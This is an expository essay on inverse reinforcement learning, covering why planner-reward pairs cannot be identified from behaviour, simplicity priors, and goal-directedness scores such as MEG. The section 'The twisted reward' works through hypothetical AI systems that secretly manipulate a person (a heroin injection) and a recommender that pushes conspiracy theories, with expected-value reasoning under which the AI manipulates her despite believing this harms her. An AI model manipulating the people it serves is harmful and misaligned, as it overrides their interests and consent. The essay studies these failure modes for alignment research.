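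Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the potential regret as "near-maximal", although the theorem guarantees only half the maximum. But if contrived rewards count, "near-maximal" is right for any assistant that doesn't randomize and always has more than one action available. Such an assistant has the largest possible regret under a restating reward directed against it, which gives −1 for exactly what the assistant does and 1 for anything else.

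Since every reward is compatible with Nora's policy, watching her doesn't improve the worst case. But the theorem doesn't establish how likely the worst case is. An assistant that is 99 percent sure Nora likes tea has an expected regret of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 if it always makes tea, compared with 10 if it tosses coins. Tossing coins would be foolish, even though it has the better worst case. However, the assistant must get the 99 percent from something other than her behavior, and it has no guarantee that the figure is right.

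How much the ignorance matters also depends on the assistant's purpose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data, and using the size of that loss to measure how uninformative the data are for a given purpose. If the purpose is to do as well as Nora, the loss is zero, because an assistant that copies her policy gets the same total reward as she does under every reward function. Her behavior is uninformative only if the assistant is supposed to do better than she does.

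Everitt and colleagues avoid their theorem's conclusion by assuming, for example, that the signal is reliable in certain states and faulty in only a limited number of the others. The corresponding assumption about people would be that they choose well in certain situations.

### The twisted reward

An assistant can also change a person's behavior by acting on her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this with planner-reward pairs in an appendix, and the blog post *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* gives a simple example in which an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. If it doesn't, she chooses a feast, and if it does, she chooses more heroin. Her policy specifies both choices, so the AI knows them in advance.

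A hidden yes-or-no variable records whether the AI has manipulated her. It affects only her behavior. Her ordinary reward ignores the variable and gives ½ for a feast and 0 for heroin. The *twisted* reward is the same if there was no injection, but gives 1 for heroin after an injection. Under the twisted reward, she wants the feast unless the AI has injected her, an exception of the same form as "unless the bus number is divisible by seven".

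| Planner | Reward | Prediction without injection | Prediction after injection | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rational | Twisted | Feast | Heroin | Yes |
| Rational unless injected | Twisted | Feast | Heroin | Yes |
| Rational unless injected | Ordinary | Feast | Heroin | Yes |
| Always rational | Ordinary | Feast | Feast | No |

Most people would choose the third row, in which the injection makes her act against her own interests. In the first row, she is still getting what she wants. In the second, the drug controls her but happens to make her do exactly what she wants.

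If the AI gives the twisted reward a probability of only 1 percent, it won't inject her in this example, because the injection has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 and leaving her alone is worth 0.5. The danger is greater if the AI can choose what to make her want. In the appendix, the AI can manipulate her into perfectly pursuing any reward it chooses, and under the twisted reward, this is then what she wants. The AI can look for a reward that is very easy to satisfy and whose pursuit makes little difference to her ordinary reward.

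For illustration, suppose that her behavior is worth 10 if the AI leaves her alone, under both the ordinary and the twisted reward. If the AI manipulates her, her new behavior is worth 500 under the twisted reward and 8 under the ordinary one. (These are totals over hundreds of steps, since no single step can be worth more than 1.) The expected values are:

- Leave her alone: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10
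- Manipulate her: 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 500 = 7.92 + 5 = 12.92

So the AI manipulates her, although it is 99 percent sure that this makes her worse off. With these totals, it would do so if it saw more than about a 0.41 percent chance that manipulation makes her better off. At 1 percent, it would still manipulate her even if that cut her ordinary total from 10 to 5.1.

*Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, a post about the same problem, compares it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. The post suggests dividing each reward by the highest total it allows. In our example, leaving her alone would then be worth 1 under the ordinary reward and 10/500 = 0.02 under the twisted one, for an expected value of about 0.99. Manipulating her would be worth 0.8 under the ordinary reward and 1 under the twisted one, for an expected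 value of about 0.80, so the AI would leave her alone. The post expresses doubt that this will always work.

*Rationalising humans* describes another motive for manipulation, which rescaling the rewards doesn't remove. Suppose a person makes mistakes and gets only 7 of the 10 that her ordinary reward allows. The AI can then gain by turning her into a perfect maximizer of that same reward. It doesn't have to gamble on an unlikely reward, and dividing everything by 10 doesn't change which option is better. Perhaps she would welcome the help, but many people would object to having their minds rebuilt without their consent. The ordinary reward doesn't account for that objection because it ignores the hidden variable. We could subtract a penalty for manipulation, but the reward would then depend on that variable, as the twisted reward does. The penalty seems much more sensible than the twisted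 reward, but the AI can't learn from her behavior which of the two is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that the AI *overrides* her reward when it puts her in a situation where her behavior has high regret for that reward. Whether the injection overrides her therefore depends on which pair we accept. The post with the heroin example acknowledges that its model can describe overriding but can't show that it is happening. We could just as well say that people want heroin and that withholding it overrides them. The definition also has no natural default, so an AI that fails to correct her mistakes counts as overriding her too.

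The twisted reward is a different problem from an AI tampering with its own learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies such tampering with the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls learning *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts about the environment that the learner can't change. The AI with the twisted reward meets this condition, since its probabilities stay at 99 and 1 percent whatever it does, but it is still rewarded for manipulation.

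The problem gets worse if designers adopt something like the twisted reward without noticing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He rates this at −100 before he believes them and at 100 each time afterwards. If there are more than two steps, a system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step will always show him the theories. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which of a person's changing preferences to serve, and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome, so the numbers alone may not determine what the system should do.

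### Why more observation does not help

The AI in these examples already knows what the person would do with or without manipulation, and all three compatible pairs predict that same behavior. When two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, so an AI that starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the twisted reward will keep those odds however long it watches.

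*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) turns this into a limit on any method of inference. Suppose Nora would want the assistant to make tea in one possible world and coffee in another, and both worlds produce the same records of her past. A method that sees only the records must behave the same way in both worlds. If it answers "tea" 70 percent of the time, it is right 70 percent of the time in one world and at most 30 percent in the other. The two success rates can't add up to more than 100 percent, so in at least one world the method is wrong at least half the time, even with a longer record of the same kind.

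*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for people who choose between two options with some randomness. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one option depend on how much more the person likes it, her level of attention, and a default that favors one option regardless of her preference. If Nora chooses tea over coffee 80 percent of the time, the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. With attention set to 1, she may prefer tea by one unit and have a default of 0.39 toward tea. Or she may prefer coffee by one unit and have a default of 2.39 toward tea, perhaps because she always reaches for the same jar. Both accounts give exactly 80 percent, and we can find a default that does the same for any other reward. A prior could favor one account, but if it favored the wrong one, we could not correct it by observing more of her choices.

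Watching Nora in more environments helps only if we assume something about how she plans in them. Even a perfect planner's choices leave some ambiguity about its rewards, which varied environments can reduce because the options change while the planner stays the same. But if the planner can be anything, an indifferent planner can produce whatever Nora does in each new environment. To do better, an observer needs evidence other than her choices, such as how she reaches them. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice.

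### The reviewers' objections

The conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018 published three reviews of it. One reviewer was favorable and said the results gave a theoretical reason to model human irrationality. Another complained that the paper made strong claims without any experiments on people. This reviewer also found the paper's aim unclear, because researchers usually use IRL to reproduce good performance, whereas the paper seemed to be more about explaining people's goals. The reviewer added that the ambiguity of rewards was well known and that existing methods performed well enough despite it.

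No experiment could have tested Theorem 1, because it holds for any behavior. The point about performance is stronger, but it doesn't help an assistant meant to correct a person's mistakes rather than copy them.

The remaining reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier paper was not about inferring rewards. The reviewer was not persuaded, because in both settings what the observer sees depends on the true reward through an unknown function. The published version credits the regret bound to Everitt and colleagues. Neither paper presents its theorem as surprising, given how little it assumes. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put less emphasis on the no-free-lunch theorem and more on their claim that a preference for simple explanations would not get around it.

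## Does favoring simple explanations remove the contrived ones?

Favoring simple explanations removes Nora's bus clause, but not restating rewards or perverse planners. The bus clause makes an explanation longer and accounts for too few mornings to justify the extra length. But adding a few instructions can turn any short explanation of Nora's behavior into a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this, and they also gave a much less secure argument that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the contrived ones.

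### What the bus clause costs

A *simplicity prior* gives explanations with shorter descriptions a higher probability before we see any data. In the usual version, we write each explanation in binary, and every extra bit halves its probability.

Suppose Nora makes the drink she prefers 90 percent of the time. If she always prefers tea, each coffee has a probability of 0.1. If the bus clause makes her prefer coffee one morning, coffee has a probability of 0.9 that morning. The clause therefore makes each coffee it covers nine times as likely, which offsets log₂ 9, or about 3.17, extra bits of description.

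The number of extra bits the clause needs depends on how many alternatives there were. Suppose a morning has 4,096 features we could mention, and we could apply any of 256 tests to each, such as "divisible by seven". Picking a feature takes 12 bits and picking a test takes 8, so the clause adds 20 bits. It has to cover seven coffees to save more bits than it adds. Each misfire loses as many bits as a covered coffee saves, because if Nora makes tea while a multiple of seven goes past, the clause makes that tea nine times less likely.

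| Coffees covered, minus misfires | Bits made up | Odds, allowing for the 20-bit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | About 13,000 to 1 against the clause |
| 6 | 19.0 | About 2 to 1 against |
| 7 | 22.2 | About 4.6 to 1 in favor |
| 10 | 31.7 | About 3,300 to 1 in favor |

Nora had coffee on only two of the ten mornings, so the slip explanation is easily the better one. The 20-bit penalty on the clause about sevens also compensates for our looking for a pattern after seeing the drinks. If Nora and her daughter really do have a game about sevens, a few more buses will provide enough evidence to outweigh that penalty.

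Nobody can learn from data without favoring some explanations over others. If we treated every possible sequence of drinks as equally probable, after ten mornings half of the sequences that fit our observations would have tea tomorrow and half would have coffee. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows more generally that with k possible answers, each still has probability 1/k in any case we haven't observed. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a bias toward simplicity is enough to succeed in all the problem domains that interest us.

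*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the standard argument for choosing the shortest rule that fits. Suppose Nora never slips, and her drink follows a fixed rule about the morning. At most 2²⁰ rules, about a million, have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. A rule that gets one morning in ten wrong has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, of fitting 200 independent mornings. Even if all million rules were that inaccurate, the chance that any of them would fit is below 1 in 1,000.

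This doesn't show that the world is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls "simplicity" vague and finds no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that one family of mathematical guarantees is tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions, which is an assumption about the problem. That assumption seems safe for Nora's drinks.

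But the argument also depends on bad rules eventually predicting a morning incorrectly. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* distinguishes two uses of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler theories. One is to choose between theories that agree so far but may disagree later, such as the slip and bus explanations. The other is to choose between theories that will always agree. Planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy are of this second kind, so observing more mornings can never show which pair is wrong.

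### Turning a good explanation into a contrived one

A restating explanation that simply lists Nora's drinks takes too many bits to be favored over the slip explanation. Suppose she makes 900 teas and 100 coffees in 1,000 mornings. A list with one bit for each morning takes 1,000 bits. Under the slip explanation, each tea takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and each coffee takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, for a total of about 469 bits. Stating the slip explanation itself adds only a small, fixed number of bits.

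However, we can compress the list. Under the slip explanation, tea is common and coffee is rare, and a standard compression program can use those probabilities to store the list in about 469 bits. The restating explanation then consists of the compressed list, instructions for unpacking it, and a statement that Nora wanted exactly what is on it. It is only a fixed amount longer than the slip explanation, because it uses the slip explanation's probabilities to compress the data.

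Armstrong and Mindermann generalize this trick from a record to a whole policy. They measure length by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a given programming language. Let (p, R) be the shortest planner-reward pair that produces Nora's policy π. The following program outputs a degenerate pair:

1. Run the shortest program for (p, R).
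2. Apply p to R, which gives π.
3. Output a planner that returns π whatever the reward, and a reward of zero.

Only the last two steps are new, and their instructions are the same for every policy. If these take c bits, then

K(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Since (p, R) is the shortest pair, the degenerate pair can't be shorter, so it lies within c bits of the minimum. The same reasoning applies if step 3 instead outputs the greedy planner with the restating reward, or the anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. This result is Proposition 7.

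Proposition 8 concerns the pair that reverses both the planner and the reward, such as the perverse Nora who loathes tea. We can turn a description of any pair (p, R) into one of (−p, −R) by adding instructions to flip two signs, which takes at most c bits. Flipping the signs again restores the original pair, so neither pair's shortest description can be more than c bits longer than the other's.

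The two propositions are sound, but how much they matter in practice depends on c. If c is 3 bits, the shortest pair is at most 8 times as probable as a degenerate one, but if c is 30 bits, it may be a billion times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is intuitively low, but they don't calculate c for any language.

For Proposition 8, c may be close to zero. "Nora picks the drink with the higher score, and tea scores 1 and coffee 0" is as long as "Nora picks the drink with the lower score, and tea scores 0 and coffee 1". If we give R and −R the same probability, their values cancel, and an assistant has no reason to prefer one drink over another. This is the most damaging result for the case for favoring simple explanations, because it doesn't depend on how long the right explanation is.

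One might hope that knowing the planner would remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss this case, but their method extends to it. Suppose we know that Nora plans perfectly, that her planner is p, and that her true reward is R*. Define another reward by

R′(s, a) = 1 if p(R*) prescribes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

This is a restating reward whose program calls the known planner on the true reward and checks whether the action matches, so it doesn't need to store Nora's policy. The program therefore consists of the program for R* and some fixed instructions. A perfect planner given R′ will reproduce her policy over any fixed number of steps. If Nora is noisily rational instead, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability works the same way.

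Simplicity favors R* over R′ here, by about a million to one if the fixed instructions take 20 bits. But this margin never grows, however long we watch, and it may not be enough if the stakes are very unequal. For example, the twisted reward led an AI to manipulate someone even though the AI was 99 percent sure that this harmed her.

### Is the acceptable explanation longer?

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum, but not where the right pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair compatible with human judgments about rationality is well above the minimum (Conjecture 9). They argue for this but don't prove it. A proof would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair, and they point out that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

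Their main argument is that human error is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner has to specify how strong this effect is for her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and it must do the same for every other bias. The degenerate pairs can leave out these details because under two of them the person never errs, and under the anti-greedy one she always does the worst thing possible.

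They also argue that judgments about error depend on who is judging. American and Indian observers explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to Allais's gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A division of behavior into goals and mistakes therefore seems to contain information about the person who made it, beyond what the policy contains. People have studied rationality for thousands of years, but nobody has found a simple procedure that derives the division from behavior.

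Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that all of this is compatible with the hypothesis that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, which he called the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*. The indifferent planner contains a program for π, and that program might itself consist of the intended planner applied to the intended reward. The degenerate pair would then be slightly longer than the intended one, as Proposition 7 allows.

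Kokotajlo's point was that the arguments for Conjecture 9 don't refute the hypothesis, though he suspected it was false. Human behavior comes from a huge, messy brain, so every way of generating it may be complicated, and the intended pair could be very long and still be the shortest available. Failing to find a simple procedure is also weak evidence, because physicists haven't finished their work either, and nobody does physics by trying theories in order of length.

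### Do biases add information?

Armstrong answered that the intended pair contains more information than the policy. We can also use the pair to calculate how far the person falls short of her best option in every state, which he called the bias function. The shortest program for the pair must therefore be at least about as long as the shortest program for the policy and the bias function together. He compared this to two compressed files. If one unpacks to a picture, and the other unpacks to the same picture and a large, unrelated one, the second file must be bigger.

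Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the two pictures are unrelated. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, the program that generates the policy already contains everything needed to calculate the biases. Armstrong conceded that a simple route from the policy to the biases might exist, but said the claim needed support and that the failure to find such a route was evidence against it.

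Kokotajlo is right about the logic, because a complicated pattern of mistakes can have a short description. Suppose Tom, a novice chess player, looks two moves ahead and picks the move that leaves him with the most valuable pieces, counting his king as worth more than all the others together. A table showing how much each of his moves falls short of perfect play would be astronomically large. But a short program could calculate the table from the rules of chess and Tom's method, given unlimited time.

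The policy may also contain the information. Given Tom's policy and the length of its shortest program, we could run all programs of that length in parallel until one produced the policy. If several do, we need extra bits to specify one. Armstrong noted that picking one of n programs takes log₂ n bits, so even a thousand candidates would add only about 10 bits.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives a shorter version of Armstrong's argument that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy. A commenter doubted this because behavior contains much detail that we normally ignore when we describe someone's beliefs and preferences. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational" explains all behavior and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

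That reply makes the planner short but leaves out the length of the reward. If Nora is fully rational, her reward has to account for every coffee, and the bus clause showed how much length this can add. Allowing for her slips made the explanation shorter. A fully rational explanation can come close to that length only by building the slips into a restating reward, and even then it is slightly longer.

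### Would the argument also defeat physics?

Kokotajlo also objected that the argument would apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as we explain a policy by combining a planner with a reward. They could instead start with a void and a law that the whole of history then happens, or treat all of history as the initial condition, with laws that do nothing. We can build both theories from the correct one with a few extra instructions, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

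Rohin Shah replied that we don't need to separate laws from initial conditions to predict events, just as we don't need to separate planners from rewards to predict behavior.

But physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. Kokotajlo's example is whether publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. Under the law that history simply happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so publishing the codes would have been harmless. Shah agreed that choosing theories only by length and fit might fail here too. He still thought the approach was more promising in physics, because the universe probably runs on simple laws, whereas he would be astonished if a reward in people's heads drove everything they did.

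Another commenter pointed out a difference that seems more important. A physical law takes one situation and gives the next, so a single history shows the same law applied to a vast number of situations. But a planner takes a reward and gives a whole policy, and we see Nora's planner applied to only one reward, which we never observe. To test a theory of her planner directly, we would have to give her different desires and watch what she did.

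### "Similar" and "the same"

Shah also offered a counting argument. If a large number N of pairs have about the same length as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the shortest is only about 1/N. Kokotajlo replied that similar lengths are not equal. Adding a pointless twist to a good theory makes it longer, so a search for the shortest theory will never choose the twisted version.

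This is a good answer for the degenerate pairs in Proposition 7, which can be simple variations on the intended pair, but it doesn't cover rivals that leave something out. We would normally say that Tom wants to win at chess and counts pieces because he can't see far enough ahead to do better. A rival explanation is that he wants the highest piece count two moves from now and plans for it perfectly. Both explanations predict the same move in every position, and the rival is shorter because it doesn't mention winning. A coach who accepted the rival would conclude that Tom had nothing to learn.

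A defender of simplicity could reply that we should look at Tom's whole life, not only his moves. If he buys a book on endgames and sulks after losing, the shortest explanation of everything he does may include that he wants to win. This may be right, but it is also a conjecture.

Sometimes the shorter explanation is also the more plausible one. Kokotajlo imagined someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. We could say that he cares about the poor and add a separate excuse for each fact, or we could say that he wants people to think he cares. Many of us would choose the second explanation, which is shorter, and we might be right.

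Kokotajlo also expected better theories of the brain to explain behavior with many components, none of them labeled as the planner or the reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI should serve and which it should improve on. If he is right, the shortest program for a person's policy would not settle that debate, even if we could find it.

In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong illustrated the difficulty with an agent whose design we know completely. Observations feed into its knowledge, new information can change its preferences, and its knowledge and preferences together determine its actions. If someone erases the labels from a diagram of this agent, we can swap "knowledge" and "preferences", because both boxes have the same connections. Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, asked whether we need a richer idea of preference than just something in the head that affects decisions.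 Armstrong agreed, and said each further fact about preferences would rule out more of the wrong interpretations.

### Can we exclude the contrived pairs directly?

Armstrong thought two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate pairs. He worried more that other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place. We could exclude those too, but by the time we had excluded enough of them, we would have specified the right pair by hand.

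Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help. The indifferent planner is paired with a reward of zero, the shortest possible reward, and the restating reward is paired with the greedy planner, which is also very short. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to have comparable lengths. This rule would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann show how to get around it. Suppose Nora has an indifferent planner and a zero reward on weekdays, and a greedy planner and a restating reward on weekends. Part of her policy is then in the planner and part is in the reward, and we can adjust the split to get whatever proportions the rule requires.

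More recent proposals often combine a simplicity prior with a score for how well the agent achieves its supposed goal. The score adds an assumption about the planner, so these proposals don't rely on simplicity alone.

### Counting running time

A program can be short and still take a very long time to run. Kokotajlo imagined a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants simulate ours and write down one person's policy in flaming letters. "Run that universe until the letters appear, then read them" might be a very short program for the policy, but it is a bad account of how a human mind works. He suggested that a *speed prior*, which also penalizes long running times, would suit finite minds better.

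Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Both add the lengths of the planner and reward programs. One then adds the logarithm of the running time, and the other adds the running time itself. The indifferent planner counts as simple under both, because it ignores its reward and takes about as long to run as the policy.

The greedy planner seems to do worse. To find the action that earns the restating reward, it has to check every action, running the whole policy each time. With 1,024 actions, this takes about 1,024 times as long. The penalty is only 10 bits (log₂ 1,024) on the logarithmic measure, but it could be very large on the other.

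Letting the planner read the reward's program, instead of only querying its values, avoids the penalty. The planner checks whether the program has the form "give reward 1 for whatever this policy does". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and takes the action it returns. Otherwise, it compares the actions as usual. This planner gives the same output as the greedy planner for every reward, but when the reward only restates a policy, it runs almost as fast as the policy itself.

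Penalizing running time therefore excludes the flaming letters but leaves the degenerate pairs with a total penalty close to the policy's. Kokotajlo accepted that the argument still applies when we count time as well as length, but so does his reply that the intended pair might generate the policy with the lowest total penalty.

### Whose language?

All these lengths depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes each length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the program for the intended pair is just "0" and the program for every other pair is extremely long. They exclude such languages from their propositions by requiring c to be small, and they note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

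The same difficulty arose with coftea, the invented word that made the bus explanation shorter than the slip explanation. When theories make different predictions, enough data will overcome a bad choice of language. Suppose a language makes the bus clause 100 bits shorter than the slip explanation. Each time Nora makes tea while a bus whose number is a multiple of seven goes past, the clause loses 3.17 bits, so 32 such mornings cancel the advantage. But if two planner-reward pairs produce the same policy, Nora's behavior can't distinguish them, and any advantage the language gives one of them is permanent.

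Armstrong suggested that dividing behavior into goals and mistakes feels simple to us because we already have a theory of mind, an everyday understanding of how others think. A language with short words for "slip", "habit" and "temptation" would make the acceptable explanation of Nora's behavior short too. But whoever designed that language would have to decide what counts as a slip, and Armstrong argued in his talk that nobody could learn this just by observing people.

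## How can one test whether a utility function explains behavior or only restates it?

We can ask how much other behavior the same utility function, or the same method of finding one, would have fitted equally well. A restating reward fits whatever Nora does, so its fit to her ten mornings is no evidence that it explains them. Economists and AI researchers have built several scores on this idea. The scores penalize restating rewards, but each depends on something we can't determine from behavior, such as which facts the utility function may mention.

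### Subtracting what a theory allows

Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, argued for a simple way to score theories that say which outcomes can happen but not how likely each one is:

score = hit rate − area.

The hit rate is the share of observations that fit the theory, and the area is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. The score is the hit rate minus the area, so a theory that allows every outcome scores 1 − 1 = 0.

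Economists use the score when they test whether shoppers maximize a utility function. Suppose people spend £12 a week on apples and oranges. Apples cost £1 and oranges £2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. A shopper contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than four of the cheaper fruit in both weeks, because each week she could have bought the other week's basket for less money but didn't. Someone who divides her money at random has a one-in-three chance of doing this in any week, so she contradicts herself one time in nine, and the area is 8/9. If 95 percent of real shoppers pass the test, the theory scores only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If prices never change while budgets grow, no shopper can contradict herself, so the theory scores zero even though everyone passes.

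Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, point out that when data pass such a test, it is hard to tell whether the result supports the theory or whether almost any data would have passed. They applied Selten's score to panel data and found that it can greatly change how successful the theory looks.

The score depends on what we count as the theory. Nora could have produced 1,024 different sequences of tea and coffee in ten mornings. "Nora wants exactly this sequence" allows only one of them, so it scores 0.999 if we treat it as a theory we held before watching her. But we wrote it afterward, by assuming that she wanted whatever she did. That method would have fit all 1,024 sequences, so it scores zero. The bus clause has a similar problem because the observer also chose it after seeing the drinks.

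Selten's score undervalues the slip explanation. If Nora likes tea and slips one morning in five, every sequence is possible, so the area is 1 and the explanation scores zero, the same as the one that only restates her behavior. We need a score that uses probabilities, so that the slip explanation gets credit for making some sequences much more likely than others.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

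*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. MEG measures how much better a utility function predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does.

A utility function makes no predictions until we assume something about how well the agent pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues allow every level of competence. For each average utility an agent could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these are the noisily rational policies:

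π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]).

Here s is what the agent observes, d is the option it takes, and the sum runs over all its options d′. β measures competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. A negative β means it favors worse options. When the agent makes several decisions in a row, the expected utility in the formula must also account for its noisy later choices.

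The score uses whichever β predicts the agent's actual policy π best:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and n is the number of options at each one. The second term is the log-probability of a random guess.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and can see whether the cheese is to its left or right. It gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 otherwise. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, its average utility is 0.6. The best β is ln 2, which makes the predicted chance of going toward the cheese 80 percent. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69, so MEG, the difference, is about 0.19.

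| Mouse | Best β | Average log-probability | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | ln 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Always runs from the cheese | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

Fitting β also makes the score independent of the scale of the utility function. Many IRL methods in effect fix β at 1. Doubling all the utilities then raises the average log-probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the doubled function expresses the same preferences.

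The mouse that always runs from the cheese scores as high as the one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and a mouse is unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by accident. So we can infer from a high score that the mouse's movements are related to the cheese, but not whether it wants the cheese. The perverse Nora raised the same problem. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this result can give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. That seems sensible for mice, but it is an assumption about the planner.

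### Which variables may the utility function use?

If we don't know the utility function, we can calculate MEG for every function in some family and take the highest score. The family usually consists of all utility functions on some chosen variables. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are just three functions to try: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it, or doesn't care. Rescaling doesn't matter, so every other function is equivalent to one of these.

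Whether Nora's bus clause raises her MEG score depends on which variables the utility function may use. Suppose that over many mornings she makes coffee exactly when the bus number is divisible by seven, which on her street is one morning in five. If utility may depend only on the drink, the best function assigns tea a higher utility than coffee, and she scores 0.19 per morning, the same as the 80 percent mouse. If utility may also depend on the bus number, the bus clause predicts every drink, and she gets the maximum of 0.69 because MEG doesn't penalize the clause itself.

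A utility function that depends *only* on the bus number scores zero, because MEG is always zero for anything the agent can't influence. Banning all such variables would exclude the clause, but it would also rule out instructions, which an agent can't influence, just as Nora can't influence the buses. MacDermott and colleagues note that some agents act on instructions, and that we can recognize how goal-directed these agents are only if the utility function can depend on the instruction.

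MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may only restate behavior. If the family of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score with respect to its own actions, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be uninformative. They propose leaving out the actions and using other variables, such as the states of the environment. As with the toy coherence theorem, this works only if the states don't contain a record of the actions.

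MEG also can't distinguish means from ends. Suppose Nora's choice of drink affects her mood only through what ends up in her cup. MacDermott and colleagues prove that she must score at least as high with respect to the cup as with respect to her mood. This is because we can give each drink a utility equal to the average utility of the moods it leads to, and this function predicts the same choices. So a high score for tea doesn't tell us whether she wants the tea or the good mood.

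### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on simulated agents in a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff between them along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30 percent chance of moving the agent an extra square up. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes acted at random. With respect to the true reward, it scored 2.4 when 10 percent of its actions were random and 0.2 when 50 percent were. When a neural network instead searched for the utility function on states that best predicted the agent, the scores rose to 26.1 and 2.9.

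An agent that never acted at random scored 37.8 on the true reward, so acting at random 10 percent of the time removed nearly all of the score. This is probably because MEG assumes that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, whereas the agent that sometimes acted at random was as likely to do so next to the cliff as anywhere else. If so, its score is low more because MEG models its mistakes wrongly than because it fails to pursue the goal.

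The other experiment used optimal agents and made the task easier by adding goal squares:

| Number of goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

(The search found a slightly worse function than the true reward in the first row, because it can get stuck before reaching the maximum.)

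When the goal covers more squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. But the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that values only those squares predicts its behavior better than the true reward does and gets a higher score. That utility function is wrong about the agent's reward, which gave 10 points for all four goal squares. If someone blocked the nearest squares, an observer who trusted the score would expect the agent to give up on the goal.

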